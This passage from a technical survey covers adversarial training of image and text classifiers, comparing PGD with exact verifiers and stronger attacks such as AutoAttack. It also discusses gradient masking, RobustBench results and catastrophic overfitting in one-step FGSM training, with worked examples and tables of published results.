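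However, networks can be deliberately trained to hide attacks from PGD. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while using adversarial training to make them robust nearly everywhere else. In the competition's 2026 questions of this type, the PGD baseline found no violations and α,β-CROWN found 45. An adversarially trained network can therefore still have high loss peaks that PGD never reaches. Because the designers planted these peaks, they are weak evidence of how often ordinary training leaves one behind.

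Verifiers' proofs can also be wrong. SoundnessBench exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN and two other leading verifiers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) showed that a proof may not cover the way a computer actually runs the network. It altered an MNIST network so that its accuracy was 98.11% under some settings and 0.11% under another, and the leading verifiers failed to account for all the ways of running it. This failure also required deliberate tampering, and rounding errors are unlikely to explain PGD's misses on ordinary networks.

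### Errors, losses and weight gradients

Most of these experiments record whether an attack exists, whereas adversarial training uses the loss. PGD can miss an attack and still come close to the maximum loss. If the true maximum of $s$ for some image is 0.02 and PGD reaches $-0.02$, it misses the attack, but its loss is only 0.02 too low. PGD can also find an attack whose loss is well below the maximum. In the one-unit example, changing the constant from $-2$ to $-1$ makes the two peaks 0.5 and 1.5. PGD then finds a misclassified input from every random start, so its error rate would match the solver's, but half the time it stops at a loss of 0.974, while the robust loss is 1.701.

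An exact solver could report the loss as well. With two classes it is enough to maximize $s$. With ten, let $M_j$ be the largest amount by which wrong class $j$ can beat the correct class within the perturbation set. Different classes may need different perturbations, so the separate maxima only bracket the robust loss:

$$\ln\!\big(1+e^{\max_j M_j}\big)\;\le\;\phi(\theta)\;\le\;\ln\!\Big(1+\sum_j e^{M_j}\Big).$$

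If the strongest competitor reaches 0.5 and the other eight reach $-3$, the robust loss is between 0.974 and 1.114. Verifiers rarely compute each $M_j$ exactly because they can stop once they know its sign, which takes much less computation to find.

*E-Globe* (2026) is an exception. It compared the lowest score margin that PGD found with the true minimum on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with pixel changes of up to 0.01 and 0.03. PGD was often more than 0.2 away from the optimum, while E-Globe's own search stayed within 0.005. If these are absolute differences in the margin, a gap of 0.2 changes the loss by at most 0.2 in a two-class problem. The PGD attack may have been weak, since it took 0.002 seconds on average. A stronger set of attacks came much closer in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023), which measured distances, as Carlini and colleagues had. The adversarial examples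 it found were on average 4.09% further away than the true nearest ones on MNIST and 2.21% further on CIFAR-10.

Error rates are an even weaker guide to the weight gradient, which can be badly wrong even when the loss is nearly right. In the one-unit example with its constant at $-1$, PGD's error rate is exactly right, but half of its runs stop where the hidden unit is off. In those runs, the weights that feed the unit have zero gradient, so the update doesn't change them, although they produce the higher peak.

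## What stronger attacks find on large networks

Exact solvers cannot handle the large image classifiers studied in most work on adversarial training, so researchers run a stronger attack on the same network and check whether it finds more adversarial examples. On networks trained with PGD, the best attacks usually lower accuracy by a few percentage points more than ordinary PGD. On some other networks, accuracy is nearly 90% under one attack and zero under another.

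### More steps and more restarts

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of only ten test images, five from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10, and the runs on each image ended at similar losses. This happened on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, though the losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks.

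"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also tested its trained networks against stronger attacks than those used in training. On MNIST, the network correctly classified 93.2% of test images after one run of 40 steps, 91.8% after one run of 100 steps, 90.4% after 20 restarts of 40 steps, and 89.3% after 20 restarts of 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 50.0% under the 7-step training attack and 45.8% under 20 steps of the same size. Since the CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, the 7-step attack caused new errors on 37.3% of all images and the 20-step attack on 41.5%. The training attack therefore missed at least a tenth of the vulnerable images, similar to what exact solvers found on small networks.

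The MNIST accuracies weaken the evidence from the restart experiment. On 2.8% of the test images, a single run failed to fool the network but twenty restarts succeeded, so the outcome depended on the starting point. If such images make up 2.8% of the test set, a random sample of five has an 87% chance of containing none. The tight clusters of losses may be typical, but five images per dataset are too few to reliably reveal a problem this rare.

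### Why agreement among runs is weak evidence

The basin of a peak is the set of starting points from which PGD climbs to it. If the basin takes up a fraction $p$ of the perturbation set, $N$ random restarts all miss the peak with probability $(1-p)^N$. If 100,000 restarts all miss, one can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.00003.

That is a small fraction, but the perturbation set of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions. A region that spans 99% of the allowed range in every coordinate fills only about $4\times10^{-14}$ of the volume, so 100,000 random starts would almost certainly miss it. This calculation shows that restarts cannot rule out hidden peaks, but not that such peaks are common, because real basins need not be boxes and gradients can lead to a peak from far away.

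Runs of the same attack also share its weaknesses. If the gradient points away from the highest peak throughout the perturbation set, every run misses that peak, even though their results agree.

Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, train networks partly on adversarial examples from earlier epochs. They used a common check of whether a PGD attack is strong enough, which is to add steps and restarts. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for 50 epochs, raising the number of steps from 40 to 1,000 lowered robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%, and 20 restarts lowered it to 51.82%. They took this as a sign that the attack had reached its full strength. But on a version of the network trained for 70 epochs, accuracy was 52.97% under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, and 49.79% under a mixture of different attacks. So accuracy can level off as PGD gets more steps and restarts,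 even when other attacks would lower it further.

### How an attack can fail without warning

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead attacks to them. An attack on such a network runs without errors and yields high accuracy, just as it would on a robust network.

One reason PGD can miss adversarial examples is that the computer rounds the input gradient to zero. With two classes, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the wrong class's probability times the gradient of $s$, the wrong class's score minus the correct class's. When the network is confident in the correct class, that probability is tiny. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient alone does no harm. But the usual 32-bit number format rounds positive numbers below about $10^{-45}$ to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD doesn't move the input.

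Suppose that $s$ is $-1$ on a clean image and 0.5 at the worst perturbation, where the loss is 0.974, and that PGD finds this perturbation. Multiplying both of the network's scores by 1,000 leaves every prediction the same, including the mistake at the worst perturbation. But on the clean image $s$ is now $-1000$ and the wrong class's probability is about $10^{-434}$, so the computed gradient is zero. PGD then stays at its starting point unless that point happens to be close to the decision boundary. If it always starts well away from the boundary, the attack loss drops from 0.974 to 0, even with 100,000 restarts, while the robust loss rises from 0.974 to 500.

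Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate, which made PGD ineffective. When they divided the network's scores by a constant, which changes no prediction, the same attack estimated the defence's robustness much more accurately.

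#### Overconfident text classifiers

Overconfidence can also defeat attacks that do not use gradients. TextFooler, an attack on text classifiers, replaces words with similar ones and uses the changes in predicted probabilities to guide its search. If the probability of the predicted class stays at 0.9999 whichever word is replaced, these changes provide little guidance.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* tested this on a classifier that judges whether film reviews are positive. The table gives the classifier's accuracy under the TextFooler attack before and after a simple correction. The attacker divides the model's scores by a constant, called a temperature, chosen so that the model's confidence on clean validation data matches its accuracy. The attacker then runs TextFooler on the rescaled copy, and the researchers test the resulting texts on the original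 model.

| Training method | Accuracy under TextFooler | After temperature calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 17.82% | not needed |
| Ordinary training, scores scaled up afterwards | 54.35% | 17.82% |
| Ordinary training, normalized gradient steps | 47.22% | 18.79% |
| PGD training, normalized gradient steps | 58.02% | 17.73% |
| DDi | 56.54% | 18.36% |

The second row shows the same classifier as the first, with the same predictions on every text, so its extra 36.5 points are illusory. DDi, which looks for a descent direction shared by several perturbations, gained about as much and lost nearly all of it after calibration. DDi's normalized step probably caused the apparent gain, because ordinary training with that one change also appeared to gain 29 points. PGD training without normalized steps reached 19.92%, so neither kind of adversarial training helped much against this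 attack.

Training with a high temperature still raised accuracy under TextFooler from 18.79% to 26.83%, with both figures measured after calibration. These results are for text, so they do not show that DDi's gains on CIFAR-10 were illusory. But any comparison that includes normalized steps should use an attack that works on overconfident models.

#### Steps that are too short

An attack can also fail on a network with good gradients if its steps are too short. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey (2026) attacked a small neural network that labels network traffic as normal or as an intrusion. They scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and averaged the network's accuracy over a range of $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.30. FGSM lowered this average more than PGD did with its default ten steps of 0.01, although PGD is supposed to be the stronger attack.

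They then varied the step size. The middle column is ten times the step size, which is the furthest PGD could move a feature.

| Attack | Furthest possible move | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | all of $\varepsilon$ | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

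PGD was weaker than FGSM at exactly the step sizes too small for it to reach the edge of the largest perturbation set. Rajhans and Khawarey instead argue that clipping weakens PGD when $\varepsilon$ is small. This cannot be right, because clipping leaves a feature at the edge of the set, where FGSM also puts it. They also take the sum of ten steps of 0.01 to be 0.30, but it is 0.10.

Rajhans and Khawarey recommend a step size of $\varepsilon$ divided by the number of steps. Even then, a feature that starts at its clean value reaches the edge only if its gradient never changes sign. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how badly this setting can do. They re-examined a CIFAR-10 defence that combines several networks, which its designers had tested with ten steps of $\varepsilon/10$, and took these steps:

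1. The original attack left an accuracy of 48%.
2. Tripling the step size lowered it to 26%.
3. Raising the number of steps to 250 lowered it to 10%.
4. Running the attack three times per image lowered it to 7%.
5. A different attack on the remaining images lowered it to 0%.

#### Outputs that jump

Gradients are also useless when a model's output changes in jumps and is constant in between. Rajhans and Khawarey attacked a model of this kind, XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, on a task of spotting phishing websites. Average accuracy was 0.98 under ZOO, which estimates gradients from tiny changes to the input, and 0.36 under Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps did not make it more effective.

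Neural networks can behave the same way. In one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer keeps only its largest activations and sets the others to zero, so a tiny change to the input can change the output abruptly. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of this kind had an accuracy of 50.0% in the original evaluation. Tramèr and colleagues reduced it to 0.16% by running PGD for 100 steps with a smoothed gradient, which they estimated from 20,000 small random changes to the input.

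This is a clear case of adversarial training beating the attack without lowering the robust loss much. The loss on a misclassified input is at least 0.693, so the average robust loss was still at least 0.69. Ordinary adversarial training with ReLUs gives a more robust network. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in several other defences, where combining the defence with adversarial training gave a less robust network than adversarial training alone, presumably because the defence also hid adversarial examples from the training attack.

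### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to avoid these failures without tuning by hand. It runs four attacks on each image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD, or APGD, on the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
- APGD on a loss made from ratios of score differences, which rescaling the scores cannot change. It runs for 100 steps toward each of nine wrong classes.
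- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 tries and no gradients.

APGD is PGD with momentum and an automatic step size. Each step keeps a quarter of the previous move. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the perturbation set. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The long first interval lets the attack explore the perturbation set with big steps before it refines its search around one local maximum.

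Croce and Hein compared APGD with PGD on 43 models, using the cross-entropy loss and the same number of steps. They ran PGD with three step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD was stronger than the best of these six configurations on 32 models. The 11 exceptions were mostly models with masked gradients, on which the largest fixed step worked best.

AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 models from recent papers, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. The table compares four PGD-trained networks with three on which the cross-entropy gradient misleads the attack. In the table, $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for ImageNet and about 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

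| Network | Clean accuracy | Reported under attack | APGD, cross-entropy only | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, PGD-trained ResNet-50 | 87.03% | 53.29% | 51.72% | 49.25% |
| ImageNet, PGD-trained | 63.4% | 33.38% | 31.0% | 27.6% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 98.53% | 89.62% | 90.57% | 88.50% |
| CIFAR-10, level-set training | 81.30% | 43.17% | 79.67% | 40.22% |
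| CIFAR-10, bilateral adversarial training | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 26.93% |
| CIFAR-10, Max-Mahalanobis loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% |

APGD on the cross-entropy loss comes within 3.4 points of the full set of attacks on the four PGD-trained networks, but is at least 39 points away on the other three. A large difference between attacks' results is therefore a useful warning of masked gradients, which repeated runs of one attack cannot give. Bilateral adversarial training, a fast variant that perturbs labels as well as images, shows that adversarial training does not always prevent masking.

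Stronger attacks can reduce the robust accuracy of PGD-trained networks well below the reported figures. One CIFAR-100 network fell from 28.1% to 18.95%, and APGD on the cross-entropy loss alone reduced it to 20.57%. The original attack was probably too weak, although some of the reported figures cover only part of the test set.

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained is a milder exception. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered its accuracy to 88.56%, while both versions of APGD left it at 90.57%. On their CIFAR-10 network APGD was stronger, with accuracy at 44.75% under APGD and 53.10% under Square Attack. Gradient attacks thus seem to miss some adversarial examples of the MNIST network. The conjecture of Mądry and colleagues was about attacks that rely only on gradients, so this result does not refute it, but a low loss under every gradient attack would not prove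 the network robust.

Differences of a few points matter when researchers compare training methods, because they can change which method ranks best. Mahdi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several methods. Plain adversarial training had 48.17% accuracy under PGD with 40 steps and five restarts, and 45.83% under AutoAttack. TRADES, which penalizes differences between predictions on clean and attacked inputs, had 51.72% and 48.84%. MART, which gives more weight to misclassified examples, had 52.71% and 47.22%. MART ranked first of the three under PGD but second to TRADES under AutoAttack.

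### RobustBench in 2026

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. They also invite adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence, especially when AutoAttack's results suggest that it overestimates that defence's robustness. The ranking gives each defence's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached against it.

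In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, trained with 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The network of Mądry and colleagues ranked 79th, with the same 44.04% robust accuracy that Croce and Hein had measured in 2020. On CIFAR-100, the top network had 42.67% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a newer attack lowered this only to 42.66%.

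For most adversarially trained networks in the ranking, further attacks have lowered robust accuracy very little. For eleven CIFAR-10 entries, the designers ran an extra attack that targets each wrong class in turn, and the largest drop was 0.13 points, from 58.63% to 58.50%. This is better evidence than a repeated PGD run, though the extra attack also follows gradients and may share some of AutoAttack's weaknesses.

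AutoAttack overestimates robustness more when a defence adds a component that disturbs the gradients. MeanSparse, an operation added to a network after adversarial training, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. Under AutoAttack, it appeared to raise the robust accuracy of the top-ranked CIFAR-10 network from 73.71% to 75.28%. But when an attacker replaced the operation's gradient with a smoother approximation, accuracy fell to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. On the top CIFAR-100 network, accuracy likewise appeared to rise from 42.67% to 44.78%, then fell to 42.25% under the modified attack.

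Another entry adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network with 66.56% robust accuracy. The combined network had 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack but 64.20% on adversarial examples made for the original network.

Tramèr and colleagues expected such problems. They argue that for any fixed attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust, so no automatic tool can settle whether a defence is robust. AutoAttack had been tested on four of the thirteen defences they attacked, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while their own attacks succeeded completely.

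### What the attacks bound

For a given network and image, write $L_{\text{train}}$ for the loss that the training attack finds and $L_{\text{best}}$ for the highest loss that any known attack finds. The shortfall of the training attack then splits into two parts:

$$\phi(\theta)-L_{\text{train}}=\big(L_{\text{best}}-L_{\text{train}}\big)+\big(\phi(\theta)-L_{\text{best}}\big).$$

Stronger attacks measure the first part of the training attack's shortfall from the true maximum. The second part is never negative, but an attack cannot put an upper limit on it, so the results above give only a lower bound on the total shortfall. Similarly, the best known attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy but no lower bound.

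An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a lower bound needs a proof. RobustBench includes one CIFAR-10 network for which a verifier has proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so AutoAttack can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.4% of the test images. Croce and Hein found a similarly narrow gap on an MNIST network, with a proved accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Both networks were trained to minimize upper bounds on the worst-case loss, which leaves little room for high-loss points that an attack would miss. The CIFAR-10 network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly. RobustBench lists no proved accuracy for its top-ranked network, so that network's robust accuracy of 73.71% is only an upper bound.

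## When one-step training stops following the robust loss

Stronger attacks usually lower the accuracy of PGD-trained networks by a few points, but they can lower the accuracy of an FGSM-trained network to zero. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against FGSM, with $\varepsilon=8$ on the 0 to 255 scale. It classified 90.3% of clean test images correctly, 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD. Its training loss on FGSM examples was 0.0056, lower than the 0.0218 that the same architecture reached on PGD examples when trained against PGD. The loss on a misclassified input is at least 0.693, so the FGSM-trained network's robust loss on the test images was more than a hundred times its training loss on FGSM examples.

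The network's 95.1% accuracy on FGSM examples is 4.8 points higher than its accuracy on unchanged images, which already suggests that FGSM does not come close to the maximum loss. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an attack near that maximum should not make the network more accurate. Mądry and colleagues attribute the increase to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces, which the network can overfit. FGSM computes its gradient using the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image can reveal that label.

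### Bending the loss at one point

After FGSM's single jump, the weight update lowers the loss where the jump landed, and the loss along the way can do anything.

Suppose that the input has one coordinate, $\delta$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, and there are two classes. Let the wrong class's score minus the correct class's be

$$s(\delta)=-1+2\delta+\theta\,(3\delta-4\delta^2),$$

with a single weight $\theta$ and the usual loss $\ln(1+e^{s})$. At the clean input the slope of $s$ is $2+3\theta$. This is positive whenever $\theta\ge0$, so FGSM always jumps to $\delta=1$, where $s=1-\theta$. Starting from $\theta=0$, each training step therefore raises $\theta$.

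| $\theta$ | Loss at the FGSM point | Robust loss | Worst $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 1.313 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1.037 | 1.037 | 1 |
| 0.67 | 0.874 | 0.974 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 1.313 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 2.182 | 0.44 |

Up to $\theta=0.4$, FGSM solves the inner maximization exactly, and training lowers both the robust loss and the attack loss. Beyond that, the loss has a peak inside the perturbation set. The robust loss keeps falling until $\theta=0.67$ and then rises. At $\theta=2$ the robust loss is back at its starting value, although the attack loss has fallen by three quarters.

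The clean input has a loss of 0.313 throughout, so at $\theta=4$ the attack lowers the loss, as FGSM did on the CIFAR-10 network. A step half as long would have raised it to 2.127. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the failure of one-step training in the same way, with the full-size step no longer the strongest step in its direction.

### The degenerate minimum

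Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, stated the problem in general form. If training replaces the inner maximum with the output of a one-step attack, a flexible enough network can bring the training loss close to zero in two ways. It can have a low loss everywhere in the perturbation set, which is the intended result. Or it can have a low loss only where the attack lands:

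$$L(\theta,x+\hat\delta,y)\;\ll\;\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y).$$

They call the second solution a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend.

They then looked for the degenerate minimum in an ImageNet classifier, Inception v3, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained against a one-step attack, a variant of FGSM that steps toward the least likely class. On an ordinary Inception v3, the attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack found, and on the adversarially trained one only 7%. The average cosine between the two attacks' perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average input gradient was larger on the trained network (0.17) than on the ordinary one (0.10), so a flatter loss does not explain these drops.

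Transferred attacks show this without any iterative search. The trained classifier's error rate was 36.3% under perturbations computed on a separate network, Inception v4, but 26.6% under perturbations of the same size computed from its own gradient. Its own gradient had become less useful for finding its mistakes than the gradient of a network it had never been trained against.

To fix this, Tramèr and colleagues added training examples computed on other networks with fixed weights. Training cannot weaken these examples because it does not change the networks that produce them. The method was aimed at transferred attacks and gave strong robustness to them, but an attacker with access to the trained model's weights can search for more damaging examples.

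### Catastrophic overfitting

Training can end up at the degenerate minimum, but the existence of that minimum doesn't tell us when this happens. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that networks tend to fall into it suddenly, and they named this catastrophic overfitting. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD and ten restarts.

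| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The collapse also happens on the training images, so the network has overfitted to the attack rather than the data. FGSM training with a random start came within five points of PGD training and took 12 minutes instead of 69.

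One-step training can lower the true worst-case error as much as PGD training does when it avoids the degenerate minimum. Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks small enough for an exact solver to check. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the solver proved 96.8% of test images safe after FGSM training from random starts and 96.7% after PGD training.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, trained the same kind of network with plain FGSM at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and recorded the collapse. For the first 22 epochs or so, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so the one-step search was nearly as good as the multi-step one. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

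### Epsilon and the random start

A linear approximation gets worse with distance, so whether one-step training works depends strongly on the size of the perturbation set. On CIFAR-10 with 30 epochs of training, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that plain FGSM training worked up to $\varepsilon=6/255$. Adding a random start with a step of $1.25\varepsilon$ extended this to $9/255$, but at $10/255$ accuracy under PGD was 0%. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at $2/255$ or $4/255$. At $6/255$, the run with random starts collapsed after three epochs while the plain FGSM run did not. This reverses the CIFAR-10 pattern, but they did not repeat these runs with other random seeds.

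A longer run also gives the collapse more time to happen. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), the random start delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70.

Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helps because it trains the network on perturbations from the whole set, whereas FGSM uses only the corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the network does not need to train on perturbations from the interior.

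Their own explanation is that a random start followed by clipping makes the perturbation shorter. With $d$ coordinates and a step of $\alpha$, its average squared length is

$$d\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}\right).$$

At $\alpha=1.25\varepsilon$ the formula gives a length 0.89 times that of an FGSM perturbation, equivalent to about $7/255$ per pixel instead of $8/255$. Plain FGSM with a step of $7/255$ and no randomness reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts, while the full step of $8/255$ reached 36.35%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion stopped all three runs early. At $\alpha=2\varepsilon$ the formula gives the full FGSM length, and Wong and colleagues' random-start run collapsed at that step size.

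### Gradient alignment and GradAlign

FGSM finds the exact maximum if the input gradient is the same throughout the perturbation set. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how nearly this holds by comparing the gradient at the clean input with the gradient at a random point $x+\eta$ in the set. Gradient alignment is the average cosine of the angle between the two:

$$\mathbb E_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

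Gradient alignment is 1 for a loss that is linear in the input and close to 0 when the gradients are unrelated. In the one-coordinate example, the cosine is either 1 or $-1$, and alignment falls from 1 at $\theta=0.4$ to 0.44 at $\theta=4$. In the CIFAR-10 run, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch of the collapse. An untrained network starts at about 0.85, which is why FGSM training works at first.

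In a network with one convolutional layer of four filters, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced the change to a single filter. It had become an edge detector that amplifies pixel noise, so small random changes to the image switched many ReLUs on. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the change.

Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss:

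$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

GradAlign penalizes curvature in the loss around the clean input, even if that curvature lowers the loss at the FGSM point. With this penalty, FGSM training did not collapse at $\varepsilon=16/255$, at $32/255$, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. The penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than plain FGSM. It also checks the loss only at random points, while an attacker picks the worst one, so high alignment is good evidence, but not a guarantee, that FGSM is accurate.

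### Noise

N-FGSM, a method from 2022, avoids the extra cost. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training via Self-Knowledge Guidance*, describe it as FGSM with a random start, but with stronger noise and no clipping afterwards. The training input is

$$x+\eta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big).$$

This input can lie outside the perturbation set. For example, with noise of up to $2\varepsilon$ and a step of $\varepsilon$, a pixel can move by $3\varepsilon$. The loss on such inputs is no longer a lower bound on the robust loss, because it may be higher than the loss at any permitted perturbation.

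Niu, Zhang and colleagues arrived at a similar method in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and gave better results. They then found that they could drop the alignment and keep only the noise.

The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at $\varepsilon=8/255$ from *FastAT Benchmark* (2026), which trained an 18-layer network for 100 epochs with each method. The benchmark tests the checkpoint that did best against PGD on held-out images, so if a run collapses late, the table shows its accuracy from before the collapse.

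| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

GradAlign and N-FGSM perform almost equally, and both fall between the two PGD rows, so whether they match multi-step training depends on which PGD row they are compared with. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation was 5.33 points for random-start training and 0.41 for N-FGSM, probably because some of the random-start runs collapsed early.

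### Explanations from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what drives the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a trigger pattern planted in training data that makes a network give a chosen answer. The FGSM perturbation would be the trigger, which fits the 95.1% accuracy that Mądry and colleagues reported on FGSM examples. Both papers describe the collapsed network better than they explain how the collapse happens.

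Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the weights of a plain FGSM run as it collapsed. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The collapse itself took about 75 batches. The cosine between the FGSM and PGD directions had already been falling for 200 to 300 batches, which gave some warning. A running average of the weights, which changes more slowly, stayed at 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

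Pan then moved along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the attack at each point. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Pan concludes that the weights drift in directions where the training loss is almost flat, so training doesn't correct the drift.

This seems to contradict the idea that the network collapses because collapsing lowers the attack loss. However, Pan's protocol uses softened labels that give the correct class a target probability of about 0.6. With ten classes, the loss on such labels cannot go below roughly 1.5, and a network that gives every class equal probability has a loss of 2.30. If Pan measured the loss with these labels, a change of 7.5% is about a sixth of the range between those two values, which weakens the contradiction.

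Resetting the weights to their average did not stop plain FGSM training from collapsing. An automatic rule that reset them whenever robustness dropped did so 68 times in 100 epochs. The collapse recurred so often that the weights were probably being pushed towards it, and Pan accepts that the drift of plain FGSM training has a bias.

Resetting worked better on a one-step method that also penalizes differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none of four collapsed with them. With resets, accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%, about the same as PGD with averaged weights, in roughly half the training time. The rule resets the weights when accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best. With a threshold of 10 points, one run reset an epoch later and ended at 7.94% instead of 50.61%. Pan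 calculates that four runs without a collapse are consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%, and mentions another run in which held-out accuracy stayed high while robustness on the test set vanished.

### Attacks with a few steps

*SORA* (2026) describes the collapse as more prevalent in single-step training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also found it with two PGD steps of $\varepsilon/2$, but only at larger $\varepsilon$ than with FGSM. Adding GradAlign prevented it at $16/255$. "Free" adversarial training, which saves time by updating the weights and the perturbation from the same backward pass, also collapsed at larger $\varepsilon$.

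An attack with a few steps can also miss a collapse that has already happened. After Pan's FGSM-trained network collapsed, its accuracy under three steps of PGD *rose* to 86%, while ten steps broke the network. A multi-step search can fail this way when the loss bends over a distance shorter than the search's step, as in the one-coordinate example. At $\theta=4$, two steps of 0.5 from the clean input go to $\delta=0.5$ and back to 0, where the loss is 0.313. Ten steps of 0.1 end at $\delta=0.4$, where the loss is 2.162.

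### What the collapse says about Danskin's theorem

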